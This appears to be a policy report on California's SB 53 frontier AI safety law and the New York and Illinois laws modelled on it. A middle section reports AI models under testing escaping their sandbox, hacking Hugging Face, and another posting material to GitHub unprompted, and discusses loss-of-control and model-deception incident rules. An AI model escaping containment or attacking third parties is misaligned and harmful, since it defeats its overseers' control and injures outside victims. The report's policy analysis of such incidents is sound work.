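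OpenAI tried to limit the bill's effect. In August 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law went a little way toward this by letting the state accept a federal rule in place of its own incident reports, but only if that rule is at least roughly as strict. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, called OpenAI's professed interest in consistent rules disingenuous because the company had never set out principles for a federal law.

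Meta launched a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections, to oppose AI regulation in California. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed another, Leading the Future. These groups are better evidence of their funders' views on state AI laws in general than on SB 53. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* describes a last-minute, multimillion-dollar campaign against the bill.

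Opponents changed their complaints after 2024. They had warned that SB 1047's liability rules would ruin small companies and, misleadingly, that developers could go to prison if other people misused their models. Much of the same industry also opposed the weaker SB 53, but it complained mostly about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws, often privately in Wiener's office instead of in public.

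Most safety groups settled for the weaker bill. Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that had co-sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. A large coalition of labour and civil society groups backed it too. The final text disappointed some supporters. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that if this were the only AI safety law California ever passed, it would be "nowhere near good enough".

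Journalists also noticed the retreat. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill* described the bill as duller than earlier attempts and noted that it no longer included the "kill switch". KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, headlined its story *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Readers of this coverage would have had trouble concluding that California had solved the problem, but most voters probably did not follow it.

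Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who had opposed SB 1047, told Transformer that SB 53's mandatory disclosures about biological risks would not make ordinary Americans trust AI companies more. Most people worried about jobs and about chatbots harming teenagers, and the bill addressed neither. Ball still thought it worth passing. If he is right about the public, false reassurance is a smaller danger than Newsom suggested, at least for a technical law that few people have heard of. Legislators could still be falsely reassured, because they know they passed it.

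### Whether the whistleblower protection is an illusion

The harshest criticism of the final law concerned its whistleblower protections. The San Francisco Public Press argued that SB 53 misleadingly suggests broad protection when it covers only employees in safety roles, and only once harm has occurred or if they correctly predict a catastrophe. It compared the law with the rules for aviation, cars and railways, which protect contractors as well as employees and let them report any safety hazard.

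Under SB 53, an employee responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk before any harm occurs, so the claim that harm must come first misreads the statute. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists but does not have to be right. The requirement of death or injury appears in the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines what companies must report and which employees get the extra protection, but does not limit those employees to reporting incidents.

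Employees outside the safety team also have some protection. As LawAI explains, California's general whistleblower law already covers every employee who reports a breach of the law, and SB 53 created new duties that a company can breach. An engineer outside the safety team who discovers that the company lied about its framework can report it to the attorney general and be protected under the general law. Before SB 53, that lie might not have been illegal.

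Much of the criticism still holds after these corrections. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who expects a model to kill 40 people has no protection under this part of the law, and LawAI worries that people will stay silent because such numbers are hard to estimate. Contractors, who do much of the outside testing of AI models, have no protection. The law also doesn't specify exactly which employees count as responsible for safety, so an employee may have to risk their career to find out whether they are protected.

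Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with protecting internal reports and making companies tell employees their rights. Sunny Gandhi of Encode defended the narrower coverage, saying his group had wanted to protect the public while taking seriously the companies' fear that a wider group of insiders would expose trade secrets or use the law unfairly. That risk is real, but aviation and railway laws accept it.

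What happens after an employee reports a danger may matter more than who is allowed to report it. The Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change anything, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to act if the danger breaks no law. A company that punishes a whistleblower faces a state fine of at most $10,000, although the employee can also sue for damages. The protection is narrow and weakly enforced, but "illusion" is too strong, because an employee at OpenAI had more legal protection in 2026 than in 2024.

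### SB 1047 or no law as the comparison

SB 53 looks like a failure compared with SB 1047, but a modest success compared with no law. No law is the right comparison for judging its direct effects, because that is what California had after the veto. The attorney general can now penalise a company for breaking its own framework or misleading the public about catastrophic risk. The state also gets reports about models that companies use internally, which it had no right to before.

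The finding that introduces these duties is some evidence for the ratchet effect, because the legislature used companies' voluntary practice to justify a legal duty. It noted that the leading companies had already adopted safety frameworks, but that their reports were too inconsistent to protect the public. It also called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law requires less than that, since companies still decide what to measure and how to describe it.

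SB 53 can only have prevented a better law if that law could otherwise have been enacted, and SB 1047 probably could not have been. The legislature could have overridden Newsom's veto with two-thirds of both houses, but it had not overridden a governor in more than four decades. Newsom would be in office until January 2027, and if Wiener had sent him the same bill again, he would very likely have vetoed it again.

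The July 2025 version of SB 53 is a more realistic alternative. It had audits, a $10 million penalty and protection for contractors, and it followed the working group more closely than the final law does. It is unknown whether Newsom would have signed it. His office took part in the talks that weakened it, so some of the cuts may have been conditions for his signature. Others may have been concessions to companies, which he would not have insisted on. Ball put the chance of the bill becoming law at about 75% around the time that legislators removed the audits, which suggests that even a weakened bill did not seem certain to become law.

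SB 1047 may have helped SB 53 pass even though it failed. Wiener said after the veto that the debate had forced the big companies to specify which protections they could accept. Anthropic praised SB 53 by contrasting it with the earlier bill, and Newsom convened his experts only because he had rejected that bill and promised an alternative. A modest bill introduced alone in 2024 might have met the same opposition as SB 1047, with no harsher bill to make it look reasonable. This differs from the route that supporters of modest rules describe, because the ambitious proposal came first.

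SB 53 includes a finding that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". But the finding doesn't require anyone to act, and in November 2025 Wiener, by then running for Congress, said he had no plans to update the law. For a while SB 53 seemed to have forestalled a stronger rule, since the legislator who had done most to advance one had moved on.

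Newsom has reportedly said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". No original source for the remark has surfaced, so it is poor evidence of what he thought when he signed the law. His later actions are better evidence. Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that he told state agencies in September 2026 to draw up AI safety rules. LAist's article of the same title (2026) described the order as reviving parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed. The bill itself has not returned, and a KUNM radio page about it dated 6 December 2026 is a reprint of a 2024 news story.

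## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach and California's response

In July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI models under internal testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools for other developers. OpenAI had not told the models to leave the test environment or to attack anyone outside it. California's SB 53 had been in force for just over six months, and it did not require OpenAI to report the breach to the state.

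Reports differ on when the breach happened. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face described the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said some days later that its models were responsible. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* puts the breach in late July, which can't be right because Hugging Face had already described it by then.

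Reports also differ on the number of models involved. The Next Web and *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) count two, while KQED cites a Bloomberg report of three. OpenAI blamed a combination of models "including" GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. That wording means at least two, so Bloomberg's figure may also be correct.

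### Why SB 53 required no report

A developer has to report only what the statute defines as a critical safety incident. AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds.

| Kind of incident | Harm required | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
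| A catastrophic risk comes true | Harm from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Conduct of the right kind, but no known damage on that scale |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but it must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happen outside a test designed to provoke it | Arguable |

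The breach met one part of the second definition, which requires a catastrophic risk to involve certain conduct by a model. That conduct includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and escape from the developer's control, and the breach was both. Stolen data could also count toward the $1 billion, since the law's definition of property includes intangible property. But nothing either company has made public suggests losses near that figure.

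The fourth definition is the only one that does not depend on actual harm. It excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and this exclusion does not apply to the other three kinds of incident. KQED therefore overstated the exclusion when it wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion did not apply. The state would still have had to show that the models had deceived OpenAI, and that the deception indicated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California officials said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

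Whether a model is being tested makes no difference for the other three kinds of incident. The state's reporting form has to include a question about whether an incident involved a model in internal use. If a released model had broken into Hugging Face while working for a customer, OpenAI probably would not have had to report it either, unless somebody was hurt or the damage was enormous. The harm requirement therefore explains more of the gap than the treatment of testing does.

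A report would not have told the public much anyway. It would have gone to the Office of Emergency Services and been exempt from California's public records law. The office must send the governor and the legislature an anonymised summary of such incidents each year, starting in January 2027. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws do not specify what investigation follows a report or what evidence a company must keep.

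SB 53 has no routine way to fix its definition of a critical safety incident. The Next Web writes that the state must revisit the law every year, but the Department of Technology only has to review three other definitions, which determine the models and companies that the law covers.

### Whether anyone had been reassured

If SB 53 had created false reassurance, the people who relied on it should have been surprised by the July breach. Legislators had little reason to be surprised, because the California Assembly committee that analysed SB 53 in 2025 told them the bill took a "very light-touch approach". Local readers had a warning too, because the headline of Winshell (2025), *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, went on to say that the law "trades away safety and liability provisions".

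A proposal for a much stronger system also predated the breach. In January 2026, the month SB 53 took effect, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the legislature on costs, reviewed a proposed ballot measure to create a state commission with authority to regulate frontier AI companies.

Some professional readers thought the law did more than it does. MultiState (2025), a government relations firm, wrote that companies would have to report a critical safety incident that occurred internally, and that the law protected contractors as well as employees. The first statement is true only under the narrow definition of such an incident, and the second is wrong. A reader relying on this summary might well have expected the state to hear about a breach like the one in July. But MultiState also called the law a small step and a foundation for policymakers to build on, so it hardly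 suggested that no further rules were needed.

After the breach, Wiener told KQED that he still thought the law was strong but that the work was not done. He said he had worked hard with Governor Newsom to produce a meaningful bill "that he would sign". Pho reported that by September Wiener was saying Newsom should have gone with the original draft.

Wiener has a good case if the comparison is with SB 1047. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI could have disputed whether the breach raised that risk enough, but it would probably have had to file a report.

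Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, called the breach "scary" and the first very big example of a highly capable model escaping and harming a third party. He compared OpenAI with a lettuce producer that had stopped selling lettuce while regulators investigated a possible link to a disease outbreak. He complained that OpenAI was admitting it did not know how to stop its models from doing the same thing again.

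Statements made after the breach do not suggest that SB 53 had made its supporters complacent. Wiener had said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update the law, but Encode had always wanted more than SB 53 provided. The state's larger problem was a lack of information. KQED noted that nobody in Sacramento could say how often models had escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

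On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI's global affairs team asked in a LinkedIn post for SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor these models for serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity duties throughout a model's development. The Next Web describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to ask for changes to SB 53.

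OpenAI's proposal closely fitted the July breach. It defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. An incident would no longer have to involve death, injury or a billion dollars in damage. But the definition would leave out some alarming cases. The day before it admitted the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped from a test environment and posted material on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That model had apparently not taken anybody's confidential data, so a repeat might not count as a serious incident.

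OpenAI had fought SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53, which it supported only after Newsom signed it. It later backed the New York and Illinois versions, and the Illinois version requires outside audits. Calvin found it "a little funny" that OpenAI now described itself as a supporter of SB 53. He still welcomed the request, because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was new to many policymakers, and it helped to have OpenAI say so.

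Quiroz-Gutierrez reported a suspicion that OpenAI wanted a barrier against competitors. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control systems company AI Squared, argued that the new duties would create a "moat" around OpenAI by forcing younger companies to spend heavily on staff and monitoring, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar argument in August 2025, when it wanted fewer state rules. It wrote to Newsom, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

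The cost of monitoring would protect OpenAI against only some rivals. Its main competitors, such as Google and Anthropic, could afford it about as easily as OpenAI could. A start-up that can pay for enough computing to come under SB 53 can probably pay for monitoring too. The cost would become a bigger problem if California later extended the duties to smaller models.

A desire for good publicity explains the request at least as well. The post let OpenAI appear responsible a month after its models had attacked another company, and it came ten days before the legislative session ended, when a change to the law was already unlikely. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its models in training if the amendment failed. But even if OpenAI wanted publicity, the request will help legislators when they take up the subject again, because OpenAI will find it harder to argue that California should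 not regulate a model before its release.

### The two laws on outside assessors

The legislature did not make OpenAI's change before its session ended on 31 August. In his order of 18 September, Governor Newsom asked officials how the state might widen the definition of a critical safety incident to cover the recent breaches, which he would have had no reason to ask if legislators had just done it. Legislators still had not amended the definition by early December, and there is no sign that they had changed any other part of SB 53.

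Legislators did pass two related bills, which Newsom signed in September. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a system for the state to recognise independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models for safety risks. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors, who check whether a system complies with state law, and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

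Newsom called the system for verification organisations the first in the nation, but WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a law firm's summary of the session, counts California as the third state with such a law, after Connecticut and Virginia.

Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an assessor, as Kuang reported. The rules are modest, and a company can ignore the whole system even if it is testing a model that can break into other firms. The legislature went further on companion chatbots, which are programs designed to act as a friend or partner. SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September, requires independent child safety audits for them.

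The two laws could still make a mandatory audit easier to introduce, because the state would already know which assessors to trust with it. The laws do not guarantee assessors any customers, but Anthropic and OpenAI have said they will commit to outside monitoring, which may give assessors some work in the meantime.

Legislators introduced both bills in February 2025, before SB 53 had passed and well over a year before OpenAI's models escaped, so the breach did not prompt them, though it may have helped them pass their final votes. Neither law will have much effect soon, since the state has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organisations and until 1 December 2027 to complete the first steps under the auditor law.

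### From the September order to the November report

In his first announcement after the breach, on 10 August, Newsom launched a programme to protect state systems and critical infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program*, 2026). The programme put no new duties on the companies whose models had escaped.

His order of 18 September, *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), went much further. It gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to report on four possible changes to state law:

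- placing verification organisations inside the large developers' laboratories to carry out regular audits
- having outsiders verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies must file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover loss of control

On 27 October, an Assembly committee held a hearing on the results of SB 53 and questioned company executives about cases in which the companies had lost control of AI agents. Leathley (2026) reported in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, promised a comprehensive package of bills as soon as the legislature returned and rejected the idea of putting models "into the wild" and then accepting the consequences. Earlier that month, Anthropic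 had written to Newsom that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks, which was a stronger control than the other company had requested.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, on 10 November. Like Amodei, they see a disclosure law as a way to gather evidence for better rules later. *Trust but Verify* calls SB 53 a critical first step that "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". It recommends that California build up its outside evaluators, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that can do AI research without people.

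Some of the report's contributors have since moved into the industry. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's expert group in 2025, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, is at OpenAI. Another contributor, Michael Chen, joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. His move is a small example of how a modest law can bring expertise into government.

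The state published its own recommendations on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced a plan under which the state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and keep a verified way to shut their models down. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown.

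The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The report advises against imposing a limit now, but AI Special Session, a grassroots campaign, wants legislators to do so immediately. It argues that it may be too late once the danger is clear.

These would be stronger controls, and the shutdown order goes beyond SB 1047, which would have required the state to ask a court. None of them was law by early December. Newsom needed legislative leaders to agree before a special session could achieve anything, and he told a press club in late November that he lacked "a partner", according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) reported that he said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations,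 and that he planned another executive order so that agencies could start preparing before the bills passed.

### Whether the law or the accident drove the response

The accident was clearly the main cause of California's response. Newsom rejected outside audits and a shutdown requirement in 2024, then asked for both in September 2026, after breaches involving OpenAI and Anthropic had become public. His order mentions those breaches and attempts to use AI to make biological weapons, but not any report filed under SB 53. Kuang attributes his change of position to growing public alarm. She also describes the panic after an Anthropic researcher resigned that month, warning that AI could "kill all humans", and several industry leaders' support for a slowdown.

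The evidence that changed his mind came first from Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, and then from OpenAI, which published its account only after Hugging Face had made the breach public. None of it came from SB 53, although producing such evidence was one of the law's main purposes. Dickens had worried that an incident might go unnoticed. People did notice this one, but it fell outside the legal definition of an incident.

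SB 53 did influence what people asked for. Two of the four changes in Newsom's order would amend duties the law created, by having outsiders verify the frameworks and by widening the definition of an incident. OpenAI also asked to amend SB 53, and the October hearing was a review of the law. Reporters could write that the breach fell outside California's AI law, which is a more pointed story than the absence of any law. A legislator who wants to fix this can rewrite one definition instead of writing a new law.

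But the audits and the kill switch come from SB 1047, and even without SB 53, California could have revived that bill after the breach, perhaps in one step. Newsom would have faced the same public alarm and could not have cited SB 53 in response. It is hard to know whether he would have signed a stronger law by September or still been arguing about definitions in December.

Other governments' reactions to the same breaches offer a rough comparison. The EU used its existing powers to demand information, and Britain still declined to pass a frontier AI law. California, which already had a modest law, quickly proposed stronger controls. This fits the ratchet claim that modest rules lead to stronger ones, but three cases are weak evidence. Newsom is also a likely presidential candidate who gains from a contrast with Trump, and unlike British ministers, he does not have to worry that the leading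 AI companies are in another country.

It is still unclear whether California will follow its modest AI safety rules with stronger ones. The only laws on AI assessors it has enacted since the breach are voluntary for frontier developers and were already under way when it happened. The stronger proposals have Governor Newsom's support, a committee chair's promise and at least partial backing from two of the companies they would bind. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so unless the legislature passes them within weeks, his successor will decide whether to sign them.

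## New York and Illinois, which copied and changed California's law

New York and Illinois had copied much of SB 53 by the time Hugging Face described the breach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, and Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. In New York, the California text replaced most of a stronger bill that the legislature had passed. Illinois legislators started from the same text and added the first American requirement for annual outside audits of frontier developers.

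State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced New York's RAISE Act in March 2025, before SB 53 contained any duty to publish a safety framework. The claim by Ziosi and colleagues that SB 53 inspired the laws in both states is therefore only partly right for New York.

### How New York's bill shrank

New York's legislators weakened the bill themselves before SB 53 became law. The first Senate text, printed in March 2025, required an annual independent audit and protected whistleblowers, including contractors. It allowed fines of up to 5% of what a company had spent on computing to train frontier models, or 15% for repeat offences. By the time both houses passed the bill in June, legislators had removed the audits and the whistleblower section and capped fines at $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. For a company that had spent $1 billion on that computing, the maximum first fine fell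 from $50 million to $10 million.

The June version was still much stronger than SB 53. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and let the attorney general ask a court to enforce the ban (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025).

In December, Hochul proposed replacing the bill's entire text with SB 53's, almost word for word (Lapowsky, *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*). New York governors often sign a bill in return for a promise that the legislature will amend it later, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. Legislators took Hochul's proposal as a final offer and expected her to veto the bill if they refused, according to City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025).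 They eventually accepted the California text as a base and won back a few stricter terms. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026)).

The right-hand column compares the amended law, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, with SB 53.

| Subject | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | Compared with SB 53 |
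|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the fullest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Same |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered if the computing cost over $5 million | No special rule | Same |
| Dangerous models | Ban on release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | Same |
| Reportable incidents | Include events that only show an increased risk | Mostly limited to events that cause harm | Same |
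| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | Stricter (California allows 15 days) |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Stricter for repeat offences |
| Court orders to stop a violation | Yes | No | Same |
| Whistleblowers | No protection | No protection | Weaker |
| Regulator | No new office | New office that can write rules | Stricter |
| Start | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 | A year later |

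The 72-hour reporting deadline is the best-known improvement on California's law, but it applies to the same narrow set of incidents. The 72 hours also start when a company has good reason to believe an incident has happened, so the company cannot wait until it is certain. Neither change would have required anyone to report the Hugging Face breach.

The June version probably would have required a report. It covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, as long as the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. By the dates in the two texts, it took effect on 19 March 2026, about a week before the amendment replaced it, so without the amendment it would have been in force in July 2026. OpenAI could have argued that the law did not reach an unreleased model, since it covered only models developed, deployed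 or operating at least partly in New York. Still, Hochul's rewrite may well have deprived the state of a report on the kind of event that such laws are supposed to reveal.

The new office, in the Department of Financial Services, may be more useful than the shorter deadline. It cannot block a release, but it can consider requiring more reports and publications without another bill, including information about what happened after an incident.

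Large developers must also file a disclosure statement, naming their main owners and contacts, before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York. The law sets no safety test for accepting a statement, so this requirement is only a little like licensing. A company that never files one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company covered.

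Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country" (*Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, 2025). He was right on most points at the time, but the RAISE Act lacks California's protections for some whistleblowers. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* points out that New York's law also states that a company may blame somebody else for a harm, which SB 53 does not. That clause was already in the June version.

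### The case for copying California

Hochul and the technology industry both cited California's law as a reason to change New York's. Julie Samuels, who runs the industry group Tech:NYC, argued that similar rules in both states would create a national standard. When Hochul signed the bill, she said it built on California's framework and created "a unified benchmark" among the leading technology states (Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025)).

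The sponsors wanted California's law to be a minimum. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that a law meant as a floor would "suddenly become the ceiling". After the deal, Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's other main sponsor, said New York had proved that SB 53 was only a first step, not the ceiling some in industry had claimed.

A lot of money was also involved, but lobbying alone does not explain the rewrite very well. Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposed state AI laws, launched an advertisement attacking Bores and the RAISE Act while the bill was on Hochul's desk. Bores was running for Congress, but the primary was months away, and one of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared Hochul, who faced re-election in 2026. Her spokesperson said donations had no effect on government decisions. Bores had recently held a fundraiser that brought Hochul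 $250,000, so at least some of the money came from the other side. Lapowsky's sources also said that Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC had wanted, and that the group preferred parts of the RAISE Act to SB 53.

New York is the clearest American case so far of a modest rule weakening a stronger one. SB 53 gave Hochul and the industry a finished text that a Democratic governor had already signed, and an argument for uniformity. The reports contain no sign that it had convinced them the danger was under control. Without SB 53, Hochul might have vetoed the bill or written her own cuts, as New York governors can, but she would have found it harder to present those cuts as a common standard.

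### What an Illinois auditor checks

Illinois's SB 315 takes its main definitions and framework duties from California's SB 53, and its 72-hour deadline, $3 million penalty for repeat offences and disclosure statement from New York's law. But New York requires a company to describe in detail how it "handles" each risk, while Illinois uses California's vaguer "approaches". New York's agency can also add reporting duties, and the Illinois law gives its agency no comparable power.

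The main addition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is its audit requirement. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, a company must hire a third party every year to check whether it is complying with the law's section on safety frameworks. A company that fails to follow its own framework breaches that section, so the auditor has to compare what the company promised with what it did. The section also covers the risk summaries that companies publish with new models and the reports they send the state about models used internally.

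An auditor must have shown its competence, including experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not tie payment to the result. But the company chooses and pays its own auditor, and no state body has to approve the choice. California, by contrast, will soon have officially recognised assessors, but frontier developers will not have to hire them.

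Auditors will also have few customers. The San Francisco Public Press counted only five companies covered by SB 53, and Illinois uses the same thresholds, so an auditor that specialises in this work could be reluctant to risk losing one of them.

The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the company can require it to read them on site and not take copies. The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

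A bad audit has no automatic consequence. The agency cannot order a company to fix a problem or hold back a model. The attorney general could use the findings to sue a company for breaking its own framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. Suppose, using invented figures, that an auditor raises the chance of paying the full penalty from 5% to 50%. Breaking the framework would then cost the company $500,000 on average instead of $50,000. That is still very little for a company with revenue over $500 million, and bad publicity might cost it more.

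The audit therefore falls between a modest rule and a stronger control. It makes it harder for a company to quietly ignore its plan, but the auditor does not have to judge whether the plan is good. It may even lead to vaguer plans, which Dickens worries about, since a company that expects an audit has another reason not to promise anything specific. The audit also does not cover the section on incident reports, although the framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

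Law firms' summaries of SB 315 are mostly accurate but miss some of these limits:

- Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes "safety audits of frontier AI models", but the auditor checks the company's compliance and does not have to test a model. The firm correctly gives 1 January 2027 as the date the law takes effect, but the duty to publish and follow a framework does not start until a year later, with the audits.
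- McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* presents incident reporting as a duty of large developers. The law gives that duty to every frontier developer, though only large ones face the main penalties.
- Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the state has reserved AI regulation to itself. The law stops cities from regulating frontier models, but not other AI.

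The firm's figures for New York are more accurate. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the same revenue threshold, penalties and start date as the statute.

### Who supported the Illinois law

The bill passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May 2026 and the House by 110 to 0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Its sponsors included the Democratic speaker of the House and the Republican leaders of both chambers. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, also backed the Illinois bill, whereas in New York the industry had spent heavily to stop the RAISE Act.

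Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes the Illinois bill as modelled on the laws in California and New York. Republicans in Congress had tried to block state AI laws, yet a Republican in Illinois could treat this one as an established approach. Dougherty (2026) reported lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley also interprets the audits as an addition to existing frameworks.

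The opening sentence of Illinois's audit clause is almost identical to one in New York's March 2025 bill, which New York's legislators had cut before June. The clause did not come from SB 53, which no longer required audits when it passed. Illinois made the clause stricter by adding the rules on financial interests and payment. But it also weakened the clause by entitling state officials only to a redacted report, whereas the New York draft would have let the attorney general read the full one.

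Representative Daniel Didech, who led SB 315 in the Illinois House, had proposed audits in an earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. That bill would also have required chatbot providers to publish child protection plans, which SB 315 does not. The Illinois law was therefore based on SB 53, but its strongest part, the audit requirement, came from more ambitious bills that had failed.

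### Why California's text had opposite effects

Timing best explains the difference. New York's legislators had passed a stronger bill before SB 53 became law, so Hochul could offer them the weaker California text instead. Illinois had passed nothing on the subject, and anything its legislators added to the California text made their law stronger than California's. Both states ended up with laws fairly close to SB 53.

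Governor Hochul could demand a rewrite because New York's legislators feared a veto. Governor Pritzker had much less leverage, since both Illinois votes were well above the three-fifths needed to override a veto. Re-election doesn't explain this difference well, because both governors were running in 2026.

Company support probably helped the Illinois law pass. By May 2026 the large developers were already publishing frameworks for California, so most of the Illinois law cost them little extra. The audits were a new cost, but they would not begin until 2028. That delay may have helped, though SB 53 lost its audit requirement despite a longer delay.

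The threat of federal preemption, where federal law overrides state law, explains less. President Trump signed an order against state AI laws about a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which may have made copying an existing law look safer. But the threat remained when Illinois acted. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) noted in April that the New York and California laws could be prime targets for a federal challenge and that Trump's new policy framework also called for overriding state laws.

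Illinois legislators tried to protect the audits from weaker federal rules. A company may follow a federal rule instead of the Illinois law only if the federal rule requires outside audits that are at least roughly as strict. New York's similar clause covers only incident reports.

An accident cannot explain Illinois's audit requirement either, because Pritzker signed the law ten days before Hugging Face described the breach. This makes Illinois better evidence for the ratchet claim than California's response that autumn, although growing alarm about more capable models may also have contributed to the law. The sponsors of the three laws, Wiener, Bores and Didech, did not become complacent. In September 2026 they asked the leading companies to negotiate a safety pact on the pace of development, with outside verification (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)).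 The pact would be voluntary, but they said it should not replace government action.

In New York, the effect of copying SB 53 depends on what Hochul would otherwise have signed. If she would have accepted the June version with small changes, the state lost a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases because of SB 53. If she would have vetoed it, SB 53 gave New York a law it would not have had. However, one of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between the original rewrite and a veto, because the companies already had the same duties in California. The final deal was better than that rewrite but did not restore the ban.

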